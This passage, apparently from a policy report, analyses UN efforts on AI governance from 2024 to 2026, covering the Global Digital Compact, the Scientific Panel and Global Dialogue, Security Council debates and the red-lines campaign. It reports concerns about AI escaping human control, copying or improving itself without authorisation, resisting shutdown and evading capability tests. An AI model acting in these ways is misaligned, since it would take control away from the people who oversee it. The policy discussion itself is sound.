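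The wording on risk in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* grew softer in at least one place. In the first draft, states were "committed to anticipate and mitigate risks" from digital technology, but in the final version they "recognize the need to identify and mitigate risks". They also acknowledge that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, "some of which are not yet fully known". This is a warning at step one, but a milder one than those Guterres gave in 2023.

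The Compact contains neither the minimum spending on governance and alignment nor the fund for research on existential risks that the Secretary-General had raised in his policy brief. Its section on AI also omits the call in resolution 78/265 to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, although the same governments had accepted that call six months earlier.

### Too timid or too ambitious

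Many critics thought the Compact asked too little. Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation describes how the Compact's wording became increasingly vague as diplomats sought consensus. Critics also objected that its aims had too weak a basis in international human rights law. Civil society groups, including the World Wide Web Foundation and the CyberPeace Institute, raised problems with its design. These groups were mostly concerned with rights and did not ask for limits on frontier AI.

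Those who did want such limits could object that the Advisory Body warned a response might come too late, yet put off the institution that would make a response possible. In its defence, an agency would have had little to do without an agreed limit to verify, and the Body could not make governments agree on one. But it could have recommended that they start negotiating a limit, or at least compared the options. It had a year, a mandate to consider an agency, and members who had studied the question for much longer. Its failure to discuss a pause is harder to excuse than its decision not to recommend an agency.

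Others thought the UN was already going too far. Just before leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, Russia proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly declined to consider it, by 143 votes to 7 with 15 abstentions. Two days later Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected the Pact in his speech to the Assembly and accused the UN of trying to impose its agenda on free countries. In July, engineers who had helped build the internet, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, had warned that parts of the draft Compact could lead to more centralised government control of the internet. Russia and Milei objected to the UN's reach in general, and the engineers' concern was the internet rather than AI.

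Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) is more favourable to the Advisory Body. The digital rights organisation had followed the Body closely and welcomed its work as a possible opening for the UN to lead coordination in a "fractured" field.

Two years later, people close to the process still disagreed about how much the UN could do. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, who helped secure the panel and the dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission. Oweke thought that a review in 2027 or 2028 might give them "more teeth", but that persuading the United States to invest in the UN would be "an extremely uphill task". Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who had served on the Advisory Body, said that a few AI companies and the governments that host them held the brakes, and that the UN's task was to make sure the rest of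 the world was more than the track they raced on.

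## 2025: the General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. It created the Scientific Panel and the yearly Global Dialogue, which governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), neither warns of a danger from AI nor asks anyone to restrain its development. It mentions safe systems and human oversight only as topics for discussion, so it does not reach any step on the scale of endorsement. How much it matters for limits on development depends on what the two bodies may say and what governments later ask of them.

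### The Scientific Panel's mandate

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main task is to write a yearly report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They may also write shorter briefs on subjects they choose, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, lead the Panel. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

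The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates from an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence. Ties to an AI company do not in themselves disqualify anyone.

The Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

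Both bodies must keep to non-military matters. The Panel can study a company's general-purpose model even if soldiers might also use it, but not a model that a defence ministry trained for its own purposes. This could matter for a limit on development, because a government is unlikely to restrict its companies if it suspects a rival's army of secretly training a more powerful model. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned during the negotiations that the restriction might exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

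### What the Panel may say about a pause

The Panel's yearly report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works under much the same rule and can still say a lot without giving advice. In 2018 it reported that, in scenarios that hold global warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, net carbon dioxide emissions fall to zero around 2050. The IPCC did not tell governments to aim for 1.5°C, but any government with that aim could work out roughly what it had to do.

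If the research supported it, the AI panel could similarly report that no existing test can rule out loss of control in the next generation of models. It could also compare how easily inspectors could verify a compute cap versus a limit on capabilities, or estimate how long a pause would have to last for safety research to reach a stated goal. But it could not recommend that governments impose a pause.

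The restriction to existing research may be the tighter one in practice. The AI industry has never paused frontier development, so researchers have had no pause to study, and the Panel has no mandate to commission its own studies. It could still devote a brief to the subject. Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and one of the Panel's co-chairs, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that members had discussed a brief on how well instruments for governing AI work, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A compute cap would be one such instrument.

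At the same meeting, the European Union and the United Kingdom asked how the Panel could, without exceeding its mandate, tell governments that its findings warranted action. The other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. He said the Global Dialogue's role was to bring in countries' values and preferences. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and he remains free to argue for a pause in his own name.

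Some governments wanted recommendations as well as evidence. The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the UN, asked whether the Panel's report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India, a member of the bloc, endorsed its statement but also told the Panel to avoid "policy prescription". Switzerland said much the same. The G77's questions were about access to technology, financing and data, so a panel allowed to make recommendations would have faced pressure to help AI spread, and not necessarily to slow it down.

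The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel includes the question "Does the Panel seek to slow down AI innovation or regulate it?" The answer is that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. This addresses regulation but not whether the Panel seeks to slow down innovation.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part. The programme consists of a plenary with a segment for senior government representatives, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The Dialogue was launched in New York in September 2025. The Assembly scheduled the first full meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the AI for Good summit of the UN's telecommunications agency. The second is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum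 on science, technology and innovation.

Two days is little time. Three-minute statements, the limit the Assembly set for states at its June 2026 briefing, would take more than nine and a half hours if all 193 members spoke. The experts on autonomous weapons meet for ten days a year and have still not produced a treaty.

The Assembly listed seven subjects for the Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy AI systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software and models. No clause prevents a government from proposing a pause under one of these headings. But the stated purpose of the discussions is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides.

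The two co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting are then to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could name a limit on training runs as a priority area, though a few determined opponents could probably keep it out of any agreed text.

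### How the text changed during the negotiations

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the negotiations. They began consulting governments in January 2025 and issued an outline and then five drafts. Delegates held five readings of the first draft alone, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025).

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) outlined a more active role for the Panel than it eventually received. The Panel was to assess AI's capabilities as well as its risks, study where the technology was heading, and "offer early warnings" about fast-moving developments. The first draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce quoted in its comments (ICC, 2025), still mentioned capabilities. The final text mentions neither capabilities nor early warnings. The omissions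 may matter little in practice, since nobody can assess the risks of AI without considering what it can do. One of the Panel's seven working groups covers advances in AI science, and UN officials still describe the Panel as an "early-warning system". But a government that disliked a warning could now object, with some justification, that the Assembly had not asked for one.

The word "non-prescriptive" first appeared in the draft of 4 June, according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), an update from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

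#### Who would choose the experts

Governments also disagreed about who should control the Panel. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, delivered in February 2025, the G77 asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", in which government representatives would form the plenary and elect a bureau, while independent scientists did the research. Many Western states preferred a merit-based process led by experts, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

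According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the first draft proposed 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the Assembly. The next draft replaced them with 40 experts chosen by an independent appointment committee, and added a "Plenary on AI" in which governments would discuss the Panel's work twice a year. Negotiators dropped both the appointment committee and the plenary in June.

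Under the final compromise, the Secretary-General proposes the Panel's members and the Assembly appoints them. He must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, a phrase that negotiators dropped in July and restored in August. Unlike the summaries of IPCC reports, which governments approve line by line, the Panel's findings do not need government approval. The Panel can therefore publish a conclusion that the US or Chinese government dislikes, but that government can also disown the conclusion more easily because it never agreed to the wording.

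#### What governments would have to agree on

The outcome of the Dialogue changed with almost every draft:

| Text | Outcome foreseen |
|---|---|
| Outline, 28 February | "Non-binding outputs" |
| First draft, 19 March | Co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Declaration adopted by the General Assembly |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
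| Revision 4, 17 July | Negotiated declaration that companies and others could also endorse |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

The plan for a resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). None of these outcomes would have been binding, but a formal negotiation would have let any state that wanted a limit on development propose one and make the others respond. Consultations on "common understandings" give states less opportunity to do this.

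On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put Revision 4 under a "silence procedure", under which it would go forward unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted a different text almost six weeks later, so at least one government probably objected.

### Why developing countries put access first

The G77 said in a January 2025 statement that many developing countries lacked digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills, and that AI could widen the gap between them and richer countries. Morocco's delegate told the Assembly in June 2026 that only a third of Africa's population was connected to the internet, and that two countries held over 60% of patents.

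The bloc used its size to change the text. Global Partners Digital reported that by mid-June 2025 the bloc was refusing to support the current draft. That draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), listed capacity as a topic for the Dialogue only with the words "capacity gaps". A week later, the United Nations' third revision expanded the entry to about forty words, including help for developing countries with high-performance computing. The negotiators also added open-source software and open AI models to the list of topics, and a paragraph on how UN agencies should help countries build capacity.

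When the G77 joined the consensus in August, it called "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" its first priority and warned others not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to give them up (G77's August statement).

This priority does not necessarily conflict with a limit on frontier AI. A cap on the largest training runs would leave a country free to build a computing centre for its universities or use AI to diagnose disease. Most developing countries have no company that such a cap would restrict. They would still have reasons to be wary, because a cap might delay useful products and a treaty written by the leading powers might permanently exclude newcomers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. China has encouraged this concern. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, promised in May 2025 to protect developing countries' right "to develop and utilize AI on an equal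 footing", as reported by Zhang (2025) in *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment*.

Developing countries were also concerned about loss of control. In June 2026 Algeria's delegate cited experts' warnings about AI systems that were becoming too powerful and too autonomous, and said that governments took much longer to decide how to contain these systems than companies took to build them.

### The vote on the Panel's members

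More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups. The Assembly would probably have appointed them without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

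The United States and Paraguay voted against. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

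Ukraine supported the Panel itself but abstained because of a Russian nominee. Its representative said the nominee helped to manage a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Tunisia also abstained, without a recorded explanation. Newsday reported that the United States' European allies, Russia and China voted in favour.

The Panel has no power to regulate or stifle anything, so the American objection does not fit its mandate well. The objection makes more sense as a concern that governments could use evidence from an authoritative Panel report to justify rules for American companies.

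The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was alone in opposing it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have done the same with the AI resolution. It announced its rejection of global AI governance a month later, at the Security Council.

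The members' terms run until 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They then had about four months to prepare a first report for Geneva.

### The review in 2027

The next planned opportunity to change either mandate is the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly "may" then decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference.

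Until early June 2025, the drafts required a review. The G77 had opposed this, saying in its March statement that neither body needed a high-level review, and it later listed the continuity of both among its priorities. The softer wording gives opponents less opportunity to abolish the bodies, but it also makes it easier for governments to pass up the chance to strengthen them.

The Assembly can legally amend its own resolutions at any session, so it need not wait for the review. But the review is a good opportunity, because governments will already be negotiating about digital technology and should by then have two reports from the Panel and the results of the consultations on common understandings. They could allow the Panel to make recommendations or study military AI, and ask the Dialogue to negotiate a danger threshold for a conditional halt. A majority could also narrow the mandates.

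### The climate panel as a precedent

Supporters present the two bodies as a first stage. Costa Rica's delegate told the Assembly in 2026 that they were a beginning and not "a finished architecture". *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) calls the resolution a "timely and substantive step towards global AI governance". Supporters' best argument is probably the history of climate diplomacy, in which a scientific panel came before a treaty. Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and states adopted a framework convention in 1992 and agreed on binding emission limits for richer countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

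But the climate panel began with a broader mandate. In December 1988 the General Assembly asked it for recommendations on ways to limit climate change and on elements of a future convention. Governments were therefore considering a treaty before the panel's first report. In resolution 79/325 the Assembly asked for no recommendations and did not mention a treaty. The comparison therefore depends on a step that governments have not yet taken.

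Pace is another difficulty. The Kyoto limits came into force in 2005, over sixteen years after the IPCC's founding, and the United States never ratified them. On the same timetable from August 2025, states would agree on binding limits for AI in about 2034 and bring them into force in about 2041. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990, so even a successful scientific panel does not guarantee that governments will act on its findings.

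On a less favourable reading, the Panel and the Dialogue are a substitute for limits. A government that does not want to restrain its companies can cite a panel and an annual meeting as evidence that the UN is dealing with the problem. CSIS comes fairly close to this view. It plays down the Dialogue's effect on regulation, values it mainly as "a powerful symbolic signal of political will", and calls the resolution a "minimum common denominator". Negotiators also weakened the Panel's early-warning role and the Dialogue's outcome, which fits this reading.

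There is little evidence, however, that governments created the bodies to avoid limits. No draft from the outline onwards contained a limit on development that governments could have traded for the bodies. The United States, which had the most to lose from such a limit, opposed the bodies and did not try to use them to avoid one. Developing countries mainly wanted help with AI, and the bodies partly met that request.

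Governments do not need a scientific panel before they can negotiate a limit on AI development. States concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 without a standing panel of this kind, and the resolution does not prevent governments from negotiating while the Panel does its work.

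## The Security Council in 2024 and 2025, and the call for red lines

The Security Council first met formally on AI in July 2023. The United States organised the second meeting, on 19 December 2024, as one of the "signature events" of its presidency that month, according to Security Council Report. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, chaired it.

### Guterres in December 2024

Guterres warned that AI's rapid growth was "outpacing our ability to govern it", according to the UN Security Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). Most of his examples were military. He said that recent wars had become testing grounds for AI and that algorithms had reportedly already helped make life-and-death decisions. He also spoke about faked videos that could set off diplomatic crises, and about the energy and water that data centres consume.

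In 2023 he had told the Council that AI posed a long-term global risk and had passed on its creators' warnings of "existential" danger. This time he did neither. He insisted that humans must always keep control over decisions, above all the decision to use force, but did not discuss whether people might lose control of an AI system itself.

Guterres urged governments to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue quickly, saying that any delay in establishing "international guardrails" increased the risk for everyone. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that countries should not "design, develop, deploy or use" AI for warfare in ways that break international law. Despite the word "develop", this last demand limits only use (step two of the scale of endorsement), because a company could still train a model of any size as long as nobody built an unlawful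 weapon with it.

### LeCun and Li

The first briefer was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download and adapt, and LeCun told the Council that people had done so 650 million times since mid-2023. He saw "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He said current systems could not really reason or plan and did not understand the physical world.

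LeCun expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities, probably within a decade or two. He said such systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control", because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape that of humans. He did not explain how to make the guardrails inviolable, and people who fear loss of control think nobody knows how to do that.

He accepted that developers should test their general-purpose models rigorously, but otherwise wanted fewer obstacles to development. He asked governments to help data centres around the world train a free, open model together, and to harmonise their rules so that they did not hinder open models. Meta had an obvious interest in such rules. The rules would also make a later limit harder to enforce, because even inspectors who can stop a training run cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

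Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke about public investment and urged governments to see AI as a strategic asset as well as something to regulate. She proposed an international research institute that would pool governments' resources and set norms for responsible development. She said much remained unknown about the scale of risks such as bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, but did not mention loss of control.

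### Blinken offers to enforce norms

Blinken described the voluntary measures his government had already asked developers to take. Leading American companies had promised to create tools such as watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated content, and to protect their models from hackers. The G7 group of wealthy democracies had extended these pledges into a code of conduct, which recommended that developers test for safety risks, research possible harms and publish their systems' limitations.

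Blinken then said that the Council's members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The word "enforce" is significant because the Council can bind states without their consent. But Blinken had only a month left in office, and he did not specify which norms he meant. Those he had listed dealt with testing, military use and human rights, so his offer belongs at step three, safeguards while development continues.

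### How far loss of control figured

Among the Council's members, South Korea raised loss of control most clearly. Its representative said that future threats to peace could come from people abusing AI and "from AI being out of human control". He hoped for "borderless cooperation" against this threat but did not say what states should do.

Other members mentioned the subject only briefly. Slovenia called AI an existential threat as well as a great opportunity, then gave examples of misuse, such as cyberattacks and terrorist propaganda. In 2023, Mozambique had suggested a treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerged. It now wanted binding standards for AI in armed conflict. Ecuador wanted to prevent misuse "without restricting innovation".

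China's tone had also changed. In 2023 its representative had said that humankind should be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments. His successor, Fu Cong, said that countries should neither stand idle nor "stop eating for fear of choking", a Chinese saying about giving up something useful because it carries a risk. Fu still asked for risk assessments, testing, and AI that stayed under control.

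Russia's Vasily Nebenzia accused the United States of writing rules for others and exempting itself. He pointed out that the US Department of Commerce had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies eight days earlier, even though an American-led General Assembly resolution promoted a "fair" and "non-discriminatory" business environment. His complaint was about trade, but a government that distrusts American trade rules would probably also distrust an American proposal to cap AI training.

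The Council adopted no text on AI that day. Two months earlier, under Switzerland's presidency, it had issued a presidential statement on science. In it, members said they were determined to consider scientific advances that could affect peace and security more systematically, but they did not limit any technology.

### September 2025: nuclear arms control and aviation safety

South Korea brought AI back to the Council on 24 September 2025, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the meeting. States outside the Council could also take part because it was an open debate, and so many did that it ran into a second day.

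Guterres named four priorities, according to an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts:

- Human control over the use of force, including a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and human decisions on any use of nuclear weapons.
- Coherent global rules, under which AI systems would comply with international law "from design to deployment to decommissioning".
- Reliable information in conflicts, with transparency throughout the life of an AI system.
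- Help for countries that lack computing power, skills and data.

He closed by saying that, from nuclear arms control to aviation safety, states had met the challenge of dangerous technologies by setting rules, creating institutions and "insisting on human dignity". He warned that they were running out of time to do the same for AI.

Both precedents include prohibitions. Nuclear treaties have banned test explosions and capped the number of missiles, and aviation authorities bar a new type of airliner from carrying passengers until they have certified it. An AI rule on the aviation model could forbid a company to train or release a system until a regulator had approved it. Guterres did not suggest such a rule. In 2023 he had named the nuclear and aviation agencies as models for a new UN entity, but in 2025, instead of asking for one, he pointed to the Panel and the Dialogue, which the Assembly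 had created a month earlier. His speech combined limits on use with general requests for oversight, and so reached step three.

### Bengio and Choi brief the Council

Yoshua Bengio, who became co-chair of the Scientific Panel the following March, spoke by video link. At the time he chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, for which more than 100 independent experts review research on general-purpose AI. He said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten.

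His forecast was fairly close to the "decade or two" that LeCun had given the Council nine months earlier. They disagreed mainly about control. Bengio told members that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" and that will always follow instructions. He believed that if developers built systems beyond human level without scientific guarantees of safety, AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He wanted governments to plan for this even if its probability was small.

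He cited an OpenAI study which, in his account, found that known designs will always "hallucinate", meaning that they will sometimes state falsehoods as facts. That supports his point that today's systems are unreliable, but an unreliable system would not necessarily escape control. His argument does not really depend on the study, however, because if nobody can show that a much more capable system would be safe, the burden of proof arguably falls on those who want to build it.

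Bengio asked for three main things:

- **More research on safe AI.** He gave the example of his own non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build a system that would check whether other AI systems behave as intended.
- **Technology for verification.** Countries may not trust one another, so they need ways to check compliance with an agreement, as they developed for nuclear weapons.
- **International red lines.** He and some 200 others had endorsed this idea earlier that week. He added that governments needed "substantial visibility and control" over decisions that companies were making behind closed doors.

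Although he had signed the 2023 pause letter, he did not ask the Council for a pause.

Yejin Choi, another Stanford computer scientist, criticised the industry's reliance on ever larger models. She said training them costs so much that only a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced ones. She wanted governments to fund research into smaller systems that learn from far less data, as children do, and called global access "the North Star".

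Choi's proposal might reduce the pressure to build ever larger data centres, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities. If her research succeeded, it would make a compute cap less effective, as other gains in efficiency would, and far more organisations could afford to train capable models.

### The United States rejects international control

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, reversed Blinken's position. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He thought excessive regulation stifled innovation and made governments more likely to use AI for tyranny and conquest.

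Kratsios also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he saw as dangers to progress. He was dismissing Bengio's fears themselves, whereas a government that shared them but disliked the UN could still address them through its own laws or an agreement with China. He promised that the United States would stay at the forefront of frontier AI and help allies buy American systems. The Stimson Center noted the contrast with the December meeting.

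The reversal mattered more than most speeches in the debate because the United States can veto any Council decision and is home to most of the leading developers. It left a future limit possible, since the US government had changed its position within a year and could do so again.

### China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said it was essential that AI "remains under human control". He wanted to prevent autonomous weapons that work without human intervention, and asked the major powers to be prudent with military AI. He did not mention a pause button. He spoke at greater length about access, and opposed "decoupling" and barriers to technology, evidently meaning American restrictions on chip exports. He supported a central role for the UN and recalled China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation.

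The Russian representative gave one of the debate's stronger warnings. He said that a race to outpace rivals by rapidly expanding a "still unknown and uncontrolled technology", without a matching effort on safety, could pose an existential risk to humanity, as the arms race did. In 2023 his colleague had called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". Russia still preferred bodies in which every country has a seat to the Council, where it considered Western states overrepresented. It asked developers only to comply with national laws.

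The United Kingdom had brought AI to the Council in 2023. Its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, now said that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that super-powerful AI was about to flood people's lives. He saw "only one way forward, resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. This approach leaves people to adapt to whatever developers build. Lammy mentioned his government's AI Security Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, but did not propose requiring anyone to wait for its results.

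France agreed with Guterres that no weapon should make a life-or-death decision without human control, and supported the Panel and the Dialogue. It saw a role for the Council where AI affected matters the Council already dealt with, such as peacekeeping.

### What the other members asked of developers

Lee came closest to rejecting a halt outright. Speaking for South Korea, he said it was "neither possible nor realistic" to try to reverse technological progress "like the Luddites", the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. He said countries should compete for their national interests and cooperate for the good of humankind. His argument is persuasive against abolishing AI, but a moratorium would not reverse progress, because developers would keep the systems they had and wait before building more capable ones.

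Lee also compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people, an image he took from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. But he predicted that if AI escaped human control, the result would be more disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which are mostly things people do with AI.

Panama made the most direct demand on companies. Its foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, said that the private development of large AI models "cannot continue to escape public scrutiny". He asked for an international framework covering both development and deployment, and for independent audits of AI systems. Sierra Leone wanted global norms to hold developers accountable for systems that could foreseeably undermine peace. Both countries' requests belong at step three.

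Other developing countries put access and misuse first. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for AI, especially in military matters. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Pakistan wanted to prohibit applications without meaningful human control. Guyana suggested that the Council use AI to detect breaches of its sanctions.

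None of the fifteen members asked developers to slow down or stop. On the second day, Latvia, which was about to join the Council, argued for safer AI but added that "we should not halt the progress".

### Morocco and Guatemala

Two states from outside the Council suggested ways it could use its powers. Morocco proposed an approach like Resolution 1540, the Council's 2004 rule on weapons of mass destruction, to keep AI capabilities away from terrorists and other non-State actors. A company working with its government's approval could probably carry on as before, as it can under that resolution.

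Guatemala went further than any Council member. Its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, said that the Council could consider "red lines for the development of AI" that threatens international peace and security, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He gave three examples:

- Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses its new abilities to improve itself again.
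- Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers without a person's help.
- Assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction.

The first two would apply to any system, whatever its purpose, so they are limits on development. A developer would have to stop before a system reached the line, which makes the suggestion a form of conditional halt (step four). Martínez made it tentatively, saying only that the Council "could consider" it, and he did not explain who would decide that a system was too close.

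### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Guatemala's list closely resembled the ideas of a campaign that had begun three days earlier. On 22 September the journalist Maria Ressa, later Bengio's co-chair on the Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech during the General Assembly's high-level week. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits.

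More than 200 people signed the call at first, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The signatories included Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI (CADE). Ahmet Üzümcü, who had led the agency that checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban, also signed. The employees signed as individuals and did not commit their companies.

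The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They wanted the agreement to hold all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds and build on promises companies had already made.

The call itself did not fix the red lines. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives the examples of AI that launches nuclear weapons and AI for mass surveillance, and Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* adds the design of biological weapons and the impersonation of people. The campaign also suggested forbidding developers to build systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that nobody can shut down immediately if people lose control of them. These examples fall on both sides of the line between use and development:

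| Suggested red line | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| AI launching nuclear weapons | Use |
| Mass surveillance | Use |
| Impersonating people | Use |
| Designing biological weapons | Use, or development if it forbids models that are able to do so |
| Systems that copy or improve themselves without authorisation | Development |
| Systems that nobody can shut down immediately | Development |

Leaving the choice open probably helped the organisers attract signatories who disagreed about how dangerous frontier AI was. It also let governments satisfy the call with a treaty on only nuclear weapons and surveillance, which would be step two. A treaty that included the last two examples would reach step four, because it would bar developers from going ahead without a safeguard such as a working off switch.

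#### Whether states could enforce such lines

A red line applies more directly to the danger than a compute cap does, but it is harder to verify. To enforce a ban on self-replication, inspectors would need tests that reliably detect whether a model can copy itself, but a model that fails to do so in a test may still be able to elsewhere.

Self-improvement is even harder to define. Bengio told the Council that companies were already starting to use AI to advance AI research. Negotiators would have to decide where to set the limit between an engineer who accepts a program's suggestions and a system that designs its successor alone. The phrase "without human authorisation" does not solve the problem, since a manager could authorise the whole process at once.

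#### The deadline

Governments had not agreed on red lines by early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. Fifteen months was a very short time to reach an agreement. States had been discussing autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that already had its own forum, since 2014 and had still not concluded the treaty that Guterres wanted by 2026.

Even the red line that looks least controversial, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, had not been written into a treaty. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was a political statement by two countries. In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome were still asking for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

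The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that governments had considered and rejected limits on frontier AI, because they had barely begun to negotiate them.

### A report on artificial general intelligence

A smaller group had given the UN a more detailed plan in May 2025 for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, had asked for expert advice on AGI. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, chaired the panel that wrote the report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The panel included Bengio and Jaan Tallinn, who had served on Guterres's Advisory Body.

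The panel thought that AGI might arrive within the decade and that people might lose control of it. It recommended that the General Assembly hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

- An observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warning.
- An international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI.
- A UN framework convention on AGI.
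- A study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, possibly along the lines of the IAEA.

The convention is the most relevant of these to limiting development. It would sort AGI risks into tiers and apply stronger international measures to the higher ones. The measures would range from common standards and licences to joint research facilities, and would include red lines or "tripwires" on development. If a tripwire required developers to stop, the convention would contain a conditional halt (step four). The panel left negotiators to decide what the tripwires would be.

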